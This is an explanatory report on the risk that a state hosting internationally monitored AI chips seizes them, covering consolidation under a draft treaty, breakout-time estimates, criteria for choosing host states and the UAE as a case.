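# Host-state seizure of pooled AI chips: siting, safeguards and breakout time

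## Pooled AI chips and the state that hosts them

Host-state seizure occurs when a government openly takes over a data centre full of artificial intelligence (AI) chips on its territory, in violation of an international agreement that put the chips under inspection. Some researchers who fear that AI will become dangerous want governments to concentrate the most powerful chips at a limited number of declared sites, where foreign inspectors can watch them. Seizure is a risk of this approach, which is usually called consolidation. A site that holds chips under such an agreement is a pooled facility, and the country it stands in is the host state.

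The chips also have an owner, which is the company, government or international body that holds legal title to them. The owner may not be the host. If an American firm's chips are in another country, the firm holds the title, but that country's government controls the police, the roads and the electricity grid.

### Why agreements focus on chips

Developers create an AI model in a training run. They feed very large amounts of data through a neural network, which is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers, and computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the network's outputs improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works.

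A training run needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive, so a foreign inspector cannot be sure of having found every copy. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues build their approach on this difference, arguing that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms.

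Chips also come from very few places. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to spot and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many locations. In the simplest form of tracking, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips do not leave unnoticed.

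The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers carry out. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so negotiators need a common unit for them too. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of the available chips, with an allowance for the time they spend waiting.

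### The consolidation article in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that DeepSeek-V3's training exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre.

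Enforcing limits like these requires knowing where the chips are, which Article V of the draft addresses. Within 120 days, each party must place every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility that it declares to the coalition's technical body. In the same period, it must submit a register of these clusters with the location, type and number of the chips, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Any later transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If there are still too many sites to monitor, the technical body can require a party to move its chips into fewer of them.

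A threshold of 16 H100s is low enough that one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds it, as do three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The figure follows from the FLOP limits. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore do a small run in about a week but would find a prohibited one impractical. The threshold was also chosen to avoid affecting hobbyists; 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

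They are less sure that inspectors could find every site above the threshold. They think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000. They consider it unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. This uncertainty matters less for seizure, because the sites most worth seizing are also the easiest to find.

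Under the article, chips can stay in private ownership. A large data centre may stay where it is if its operator accepts monitoring. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and the inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. A pooled facility may therefore be a working data centre or little more than a guarded store for switched-off chips.

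Scher and colleagues do not regard consolidation as good in itself. Parties might leave chips scattered if the chips had secure built-in mechanisms that let other states check their use remotely. Scher and colleagues expect these mechanisms to need two to five more years of development, and until then they see destroying the existing stock as the only workable alternative to consolidation.

### What governments have agreed so far

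No consolidation treaty is in force, and the measures Washington and Beijing announced in autumn 2026 fall far short of one. After Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither statement contains a limit on training or a duty to declare chips. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks even this may be close to the most the relationship can bear now.

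Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

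US policy on chips is moving away from pooling. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such remote use would make it tolerable for an owner to let its chips be moved. The policy could still change, since another Trump–Xi meeting was days away in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

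### Who the host is

Consolidation can mean monitoring chips in place, moving them to a hub in the same country, or pooling them abroad. Article V deals with chips within each party's own jurisdiction, so it covers monitoring in place and the domestic hub.

Monitoring in place leaves the hardware where it is, and the operator keeps running it while inspectors and cameras monitor its use. Most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China, so the main host states are the two powers that the agreement most needs to restrain. A host government could seize the hardware by expelling the inspectors, taking down the cameras and directing the operator to start a forbidden run, without storming a site or moving any racks. In many cases the owner would be one of its own companies, subject to its courts.

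A domestic hub keeps the chips under the same state's jurisdiction, but it would make the country's smaller clusters easier for the government to use. Before the move, the government would have had to collect them from many firms and universities, find a building with enough power and cooling, and connect everything. Most of that work would already have been completed under the agreement.

Pooling abroad means sending chips to a third country or to a site under an international body. Only this arrangement can give a state chips that it never had. The host might be a small country with no AI industry, and the owners might be foreign companies or rival governments. Harack and colleagues consider pooling resources towards a common goal a type of agreement that states could verify today, because shared institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing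 the pool. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core state interests. Their finding covers what members can see while the institution functions, but not what happens to the chips if the host shuts the other members out.

### Seizure and other ways of losing control

Seizure is open, and the host's own government carries it out. Both features separate it from other failures that call for different remedies.

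In secret diversion, the host lets the inspectors stay but hides its cheating from them. It might report 500 working chips as broken and ship them to a military laboratory. The MIRI draft guards against this by counting a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. Better inspection is the natural remedy for diversion, but it provides little more than an alarm against seizure. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

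Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then lawfully withdraws. The result may look much like seizure, with chips on the host's soil and no inspectors, but other states would have a weaker legal case against the host because lawful withdrawal doesn't break the agreement. The parties would therefore have to set terms in advance for what happens to the chips. Withdrawal and seizure can also be hard to distinguish, since a government that wants to break out has every reason to call its seizure a withdrawal.

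Theft happens without the host's approval. A technician and a driver who take one GB200 NVL72 server have stolen more than the 16-chip threshold, but far fewer chips than anyone would need for a frontier model. Guards, seals and inventories address this risk. In capture by an invader, a neighbour's army takes the province and the data centre with it. The host has not broken any promises it made about title and access, but those promises bind the invader only if it had signed them too.

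### The argument against pooling

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement to gain the capability it forbids. The argument that pooling could make breakout easier has four steps.

1. Pooling aids inspection. With present-day chips, inspectors need to be in the building, and a handful of buildings is a smaller job than thousands. Scher and Thiergart add that centralising computing power reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial. Hardly anyone disputes this step.
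2. Pooling puts usable capacity under one state's physical control. The 16 chips that would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP make a useful comparison. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would get there in about three hours. No real run would scale so neatly, and crossing a legal threshold is a long way from building a superintelligence, but the gap between the figures shows what a large site is worth to whoever holds it.
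3. Physical control can outlast legal promises. One government signs the agreement and a later one may inherit the building. North Korea once belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and acquired nuclear weapons all the same. The claim is only that a host can keep the chips after it has stopped keeping its word. Most hosts might never try.
4. Pooling may therefore create the breakout that it is supposed to prevent.

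The strength of this argument depends on what the host had before the agreement. The argument is weak when chips are monitored in place, because the United States and China would have the same chips without any agreement, and inspection prevents them from using those chips secretly. It is stronger for a domestic hub, where the government would no longer need to gather scattered hardware. It is strongest for pooling abroad, because a state that could not have attempted a large training run would gain the means to do so.

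Scher and colleagues at MIRI draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They list limiting breakout among the reasons to consolidate: chips in known places are easier to watch and disable, and a state that expects to lose them has less reason to try. The parallel notes on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, If Anyone Builds It, are blunter and refer to destroying the chips. Scher and colleagues also concede that letting chips exist may leave breakout time, the interval between the decision to break out and the forbidden capability, too short. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still keep the chips because existing AI has uses, and they trust that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. That trust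 is justified only if breakout time is longer than the response window, the time other states have to act effectively after detecting the breakout.

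## Estimating how soon a host could use seized chips

A state's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors can calculate it because they know roughly how much uranium the state holds and how fast its plants can enrich it, and they schedule their visits to match. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that AI has nothing comparable. New capabilities can arrive unexpectedly, and researchers do not have a good understanding of how the computation used to train a model relates to its performance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how long an actor would need to build an AI data centre or reach a particular capability from different starting points. They leave this as one of about 400 open research questions.

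A rough estimate for a seized data centre is still possible if the analyst first decides what the host is trying to achieve. Three times then make up the total:

breakout time = time to gain control + time to restore service + time to compute

Simple arithmetic gives the computing time, but the other two times require judgement, and at a large site they often determine the total. Adding the three times somewhat overstates the total because the stages can overlap. For example, engineers can prepare software while soldiers are still securing the building.

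### Fixing the finish line

A forbidden training run is the easiest endpoint to define when estimating breakout time. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a host breaks out in the legal sense when a training run passes 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Both limits are cautious because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A host that only just passed 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have used less computation than either of these models, which anyone can download. It might get a better model for the same computation, because training methods keep improving.

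A host that wanted to match the biggest AI developers would need far more computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was its largest published estimate as of September 2025, and an undated overview on its website lists the same training run as the largest known. Developers may have completed larger runs since then without publishing a figure.

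Some hosts might not want to train anything at first. They could load a capable existing model onto the seized chips and run many copies of it to write code, design experiments and look for better training methods. The estimate would then measure the time until the host can use existing models for AI research on a large scale. The host can do this as soon as the chips work and the model is loaded, so the estimate includes almost no computing time.

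The most important endpoint for a breakout estimate is a lead that rivals cannot recover. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the rivals are doing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American data centres held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Seizing an average site in that group would give a host a little over 1 percent of the world's supply. That would hardly produce a lead while everyone else was training freely, but it could if the rest of the world had stopped and only the host was training.

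Even overtaking a rival may not be decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches up with the halted leader after 12 months, which Gan counts as the loss of the leader's strategic position. But a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower's research is much slower once it has nobody ahead to learn from. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters only if it can use that lead before then. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country could do, but an analyst who measures breakout against a rival also has to determine whether a temporary lead would be useful.

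### The time to compute

The length of a training run is

time = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the total FLOP the run needs, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. The examples here use p = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly what an H100 can do at 8-bit precision, and u = 0.5. Each chip then performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A seized site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 10²⁰, so it needs 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It needs five million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach 5 × 10²⁶.

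| H100-equivalents | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72 days | 2 years | 990 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 5.8 days |

No site had a million H100-equivalents when such schemes were first published, but the largest sites are getting close. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 100,000 in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months. In late October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the figure for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 764,000. A site of that size would take 7.6 days to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

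The assumptions about speed are generous to the host. The notes on If Anyone Builds It make the same assumptions and call them realistic but optimistic. A team that had to train at 16-bit precision would get half the speed, so the run would take about 117 days instead of 58. A team that knew how to use 8-bit precision would train faster but gain no legal advantage, because the MIRI draft counts each lower-precision operation in full. Utilisation depends on how well engineers spread the work over thousands of chips and how quickly they recover from faults. If an inexperienced team achieved only 10 percent utilisation, the run would take 289 days.

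C is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it labels its central figure speculative. A host with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need between 6 and 23 days to repeat this run.

C also falls over time if the aim is a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach that level by two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵, and the 58 days would shrink to 6.4 with the same chips. Progress can also come in jumps, and one estimate they cite is that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. This is why their draft restricts research into algorithms as well as the size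 of training runs. An estimate of breakout time for a pooled facility therefore needs a date and regular updates.

The final run is only part of the computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find out which training recipes work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A host that already has a tested recipe can skip most of them. If a host without one used as much computation on experiments as on the final run, 58 days would become 116, and its engineers would still need time between experiments to study the results. If it skipped the experiments, it might get a weaker model. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any previous model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as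 GPT-5, and some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were behind those of its competitors.

### The time to gain control

Gaining control starts with the decision to seize and ends when the host's own people can give the machines instructions. Troops could probably occupy a building within hours, but the operator's administrators would still run the systems. If the operator is a domestic company that obeys its government, the host gains the building and the systems together. If the operator is foreign, its staff may leave the country or refuse to help, and the host may be unable to use the machines at first. Russia kept leased foreign aircraft against their owners' wishes, which shows that a government can hold on to valuable equipment. But no government is known to have seized an AI data centre for its computing power, so any estimate of how long this stage would take is a guess.

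The starting point also matters, because other states can respond only once they notice something. A government might spend a year hiring engineers, collecting training data, testing a recipe on a small cluster and stocking spare parts before it expelled any inspectors. Its breakout time would be more than a year, but its rivals might see only the last few weeks. The analyst should therefore make two estimates, one starting from the host's decision to seize the chips and the other from the first act that outsiders would be likely to detect. The second estimate should leave out everything the host could have finished quietly beforehand, and it is the one to compare with the response window.

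The responding country also needs time to restart its own development. In Gan's model, the window for answering a secret advance is the rival's catch-up time minus this restart time. In his main example, both countries find the pause worth its monitoring costs until month 18.9 if the responder can restart at once, until month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

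### The time to restore service

If a data centre is already running and its staff are willing to help, the host may have to restore almost nothing. Otherwise it has to restore electricity, cooling, the network between the chips and the software that runs them. It also needs people who understand that software, training data and, for some purposes, the files of an existing model.

Supplying electricity is a serious burden at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A host that seized such a site would have to supply that much power throughout the run, and a small country might have to cut off other users. Meta's Los Lunas site, which has 134,000 H100-equivalents, needs only 118 megawatts by Epoch's estimate,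 and many more governments could supply that. The cooling also has to work, or the operators will have to slow the chips or switch them off.

Network damage would hinder a large training run much more than mass use of an existing model, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. A host that repaired only part of the network might have ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips instead of the single cluster of 100,000 it had expected, and each would need 1.6 years to reach the Grok 4 compute figure. For mass use, each cluster could run its own copies of the model.

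Chips in storage take the longest to bring into use. There are no published figures for restarting a store of switched-off AI chips. The nearest substitute comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which assumes that new chips are first used one or two quarters after delivery, based on typical installation periods at commercial AI cloud companies. A host might be faster if the racks were already in a powered building and slower if it lacked contractors who had done the work before. Unless it seizes a finished site or has another suitable building, the host must also build one. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites about four months for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site.

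The following totals are for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The one-week delay is only an assumption for a running site whose staff cooperate. The longer delays apply Epoch's figure of one or two quarters to stored chips and add no time for gaining control.

| Control and restoration | Total with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Total with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 65 days | 13 days |
| 3 months | 149 days | 97 days |
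| 6 months | 240 days | 188 days |

Ten times as many chips cut breakout time by 80 percent if the delay is one week, but by only about a fifth if it is six months. A host with a million idle chips would finish much later than a host with 100,000 chips already running. For the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, computing takes hours at most on either site, and nearly all the breakout time is spent taking control of the site and restoring it. To improve an estimate for a large site, an analyst should therefore spend little effort on chip speeds and a lot on how the host would get the site working.

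### Staff, spare parts and imports

Skilled people shorten all three stages. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier AI research. The United States and China already have many of them. A small host with no AI industry would have to recruit them before the seizure, which might reveal its plan, or persuade the operator's staff to stay. Without such people, restoration would take longer, utilisation would be lower and failed experiments would waste more computation. Such a host would find it easier to run an existing model than to train a large new one.

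A lack of replacement chips would do little to slow a short breakout. If 2 percent of the chips failed each month and an import ban stopped the host from replacing any, a 58-day run would take about one day longer. After a year, though, the host would have lost more than a fifth of its chips, so a ban could gradually slow a long research programme. Shortages of other components could do more harm, since thousands of working chips may sit idle if a site can't replace a failed pump or network switch. An import ban therefore has the most effect on a site that was incomplete when the host seized it, and the least on a running site with plenty of spare parts. The host can also anticipate a ban and stockpile what it needs.

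### Model weights and AI that can do research

A trained model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A pooled facility may well hold weights legitimately, since the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It list running old models among the permitted uses. A host that seized such a site could get both a finished model and the hardware to run it. The host could also train the model further, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft's 10²³ limit for this in 17 minutes.

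If the model weights are stored off-site, the host has to find a substitute. It could quickly bring in its own model or download a public one, and would have to spend weeks or months on a training run only if it needed a better model. Weights are also easy to copy, so keeping them off-site delays the host only if it has not already obtained a copy. The analyst therefore needs to consider every model the host could obtain, not just those on the machines.

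How much this matters depends on what the best available model can do. If it can answer questions and write ordinary software, the seized site is useful to the host's economy. If it can do AI research, the host may be able to use it to make better models, and the size of the seizure becomes a much weaker guide to the danger. Scher and colleagues write that AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control inference (the running of trained models) as well as training, which would require more invasive inspection.

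The site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 1.6 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give other states a long time to act. But if the host first used research-capable AI to find algorithmic improvements worth two years of the historical trend, it could reach the same capability with a ninth of the computation, and the run would last 64 days. That is nearly as fast as a site ten times the size would be with the old methods.

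Gan's model gives another reason why a small seizure could be dangerous. It treats the speed of AI research as the productivity of the AI models assisting with it, multiplied by the square root of the computing power in use. With the same AI models, a programme with a hundredth of the computing power therefore moves at a tenth of the speed. Gan also assumes that an AI model that surpasses human scientists in every field is ten times as productive as one that can automate machine learning engineering. On these assumptions, a host with the stronger model could keep pace with a rival that had the weaker one and a hundred times as much computing power.

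Gan's formula also gives a rough estimate for a larger seizure. If a host quadrupled its research computing power overnight, and that power then kept growing at his assumed rate, the host would make in about seven months the progress that would otherwise have taken it 12.

There are good reasons to doubt that a seized site would progress this fast. The AI systems doing the research would compete for chips with the experiments they design. The historical rate of algorithmic progress came from a worldwide field with far more people and hardware than one host would have. Gan also assumed the figures for research productivity rather than measuring them. A small site might find a few easy improvements and then stall. But nobody can yet rule out such fast progress, so an agreement has to hold even if it happens.

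The risk also depends on when governments stop AI development. Scher and colleagues want to halt it before AI can automate AI research, and in 2025 they cited independent experts whose median dates for that point ranged from 2028 to 2033. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China continue development under joint supervision and pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. By then, a data centre running the best permitted models would hold the weights of models capable of research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the computing power that countries build up under such a deal as "dry tinder", because it would make AI progress faster and harder to control if the deal collapsed.

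For a site where such models are available, the formula should count only the time up to restoration. Once the host can run the models at scale, it may make progress that no one can predict from the number of chips, so other states cannot safely count the computing time as part of their response window. If the site is already running with cooperative staff and the weights loaded, those states would have only as long as the host needs to take control.

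## Choosing the host state

If a host could start using a seized site within days, other states would have almost no time to respond. The designers of a pooling scheme would therefore look for a host with little ability to use the chips and little reason to take them. But the host must also keep the chips away from everyone else, which a country too weak to use them may be unable to do.

### What the criteria protect against

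A lack of domestic AI expertise slows the host at every stage of breakout. This protection weakens over time because local technicians learn by running the facility lawfully and the host can hire foreign experts. A country that was a safe choice when it signed may be a poor one ten years later, so the parties would need to reassess it periodically.

Political stability, which is distinct from democracy, reduces the risk that the host will come under a government that never accepted the agreement. Frequent changes of government need not make a country unstable in this sense, since successive parliaments can keep the same treaties for decades, whereas a ruler without an opposition can drop a policy overnight. Democracy may also make preparations for a seizure easier to spot, because officials and journalists are freer to speak. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a related argument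 about which countries lead in AI in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures.

A host that is independent of the United States and China is less likely to seize the chips on another state's behalf. A state that relies on either power for weapons, loans or chips might hand over the site if that power asks. Both powers also have to believe the host is independent, which rules out most of their allies.

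The host also needs to defend the site against invaders, raiders and attacks like the Iranian drone strikes that damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Scher and Thiergart advise against using a military base for this, because inspections are much harder where inspectors might learn military secrets. Air defences that keep out a neighbour's aircraft would also shield the host from states that wanted to reverse a seizure.

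A working site needs a reliable electricity supply, but a host with plenty of spare power can keep the site running after expelling the inspectors. For a store of switched-off chips, a weak grid is an advantage because it makes the chips harder to run if the host seizes them.

The last criterion is what the host would lose by seizing the chips. Other states could freeze its foreign investments, stop trading with it, withdraw military protection or refuse to sell it more chips. Unlike the other criteria, this one can deter a host that is able to use the site. It works only if the host expects other states to carry out their threats, and it works badly if the host believes one successful training run would make those losses unimportant.

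A host can also get part of what it wants without openly seizing the chips. Brookings' scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. Even close allies have such powers. A court order could give the host a copy of a model's weights while inspectors were still on site, so a comparison of hosts needs to cover their surveillance and emergency laws as well as the number of engineers they have.

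### How building speed limits the choice

Companies chose most of the sites that now hold large numbers of chips for commercial reasons. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and found that delay reduces its value more than any other outside factor they tested. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

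Developers therefore favour countries where they can switch on the chips soonest. The average time from project approval to running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 24 months in the United States. Most of the other countries take two to three years, and Germany is the slowest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and delays could change the ranking. If war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would drop from the top two to fourth. If American projects slipped by a year, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

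These times far exceed the 120-day deadline in the MIRI draft, so the parties would have to rely on existing buildings. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large site in operation when the Carnegie study came out. A country without a data centre could still be a host if it only had to store switched-off chips, since that takes guards and seals but hardly any electricity.

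How quickly a site can be built in a country is also a poor guide to how safe the chips would be there. Cheap energy, quick permits and government money attract developers, and all three would help a host run and expand the site after a seizure. If companies keep choosing sites for speed, they may install many chips in a country before diplomats have assessed whether it is a suitable host.

### The small neutral state

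A small country with no AI companies, no great-power patron and a long record of keeping treaties seems well suited to host the chips. It could not train a leading model with its own people, but it might struggle to power the largest sites.

Some countries have accepted comparable duties. Kazakhstan houses a reserve of reactor fuel for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Luxembourg's arrangement with Estonia is a closer match in size. According to the business outlet EnterpriseAM, Estonia has since 2019 kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. But Luxembourg has little reason to break that promise, because the databases are useful mainly to Estonia, whereas AI chips are valuable to anyone who can run them.

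A small host doesn't have to run the chips itself, either. It could sell access to them over a network. A foreign buyer could supply the engineers, the training recipe and the model, while the host supplied the building and the electricity, so the host's lack of expertise would hardly matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The price might be much higher under a treaty that had made computing power scarce, although the host would have to find a buyer willing to defy the treaty too.

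The November rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, targets remote use of this kind.

The host might instead side with one of the great powers. A small state that expelled the inspectors would expect retaliation and need a protector. The power most willing to protect it might be the one that wanted the chips. That power would gain a large site without seizing it, and could say it was only answering a request for help.

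A host that wants to keep its word could still be coerced. A stronger neighbour could threaten to cut off gas or trade unless the host let the neighbour's engineers into the building, and it could invade if threats failed. The chips would give the neighbour a new reason to attack, and a neutral host is more exposed because it usually has no allies with a duty to defend it. According to Brookings, no agreement negotiated with the host can guarantee the physical safety of the computers.

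Foreign guards could make the site safer but would reduce the host's independence. A joint guarantee from the United States and China could also make it safer, but would be worthless if either country was the attacker. Spreading the chips over several hosts would make each site less tempting, as would sending the small state only chips that need months of work before anyone can use them.

### Third countries that could confiscate the chips

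The host's power to seize chips is a danger in most pooling schemes, but Scher and colleagues also suggest an arrangement that depends on it, in which key infrastructure could sit in third countries so that it could be confiscated or destroyed if a party withdrew from the agreement.

Placing some of each country's chips in a third country would address the worry about lawful withdrawal. China would keep all its chips after withdrawing if they were all in China, but it would lose any that were in a third country, and nobody would have to attack Chinese territory to take them. The same would be true of American chips.

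The host must be willing to act quickly against the chips' owner. It must also be able to resist the owner's demands to return the chips, which a small state might not manage against a great power. It does not need AI expertise, because destroying chips is much easier than using them.

If the host destroys the chips, nobody can use them, but a host that confiscates them may end up with a working data centre and the means to start a forbidden training run of its own. Somebody then has to restrain the host, and it may be hard to find a party that can be relied on to do so. The owner has left the agreement and can no longer appeal to it. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so if one of them withdrew, the other would dominate the remaining council and might want the confiscated chips for itself.

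A host that was allowed to keep the chips would have a reason to declare too early that the owner had withdrawn. The parties could remove this incentive by allowing the host to destroy the chips but not keep them. They could also require a body that neither the host nor any single great power controls to confirm the withdrawal. These rules would make the host's duty clear, but they would not physically stop it from keeping the chips.

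The owners would find it hard to agree on a host state. A great power would want to send its chips to a friendly country that would never confiscate them, while its rival would insist on one that would do so. Few countries could satisfy both.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is the most useful real case because it is wealthy, has its own AI ambitions, and is where American companies plan to put a very large number of chips. According to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, the planned UAE-US campus in Abu Dhabi would have a capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt of that is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster involving the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

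The campus would not be a pooled facility, since no treaty covers it and no rival power would inspect it, but it suggests how many chips a wealthy host might hold. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's Los Lunas site, one gigawatt would run about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and five gigawatts about 5.7 million. With 1.1 million, a skilled team would need about five days to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

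The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, sets the American terms for this hosting arrangement. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also includes G42 and its affiliate Core42, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. To stay on the list after that date, they must become US companies or apply for a new approval.

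June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the rule does not specify what becoming a US company means. It could require an American headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. The answer has a limited effect on the risk of seizure. American courts would have more power over an American G42, but the data centre would still be in Abu Dhabi, with Emirati police controlling access to it.

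The US approval of the UAE government, which would carry out any seizure, has no expiry date. The rule's only deadline applies to two companies. Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence, but the approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Other US restrictions on forbidden uses and users still apply, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country.

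#### Does hosting bind the UAE or strengthen it?

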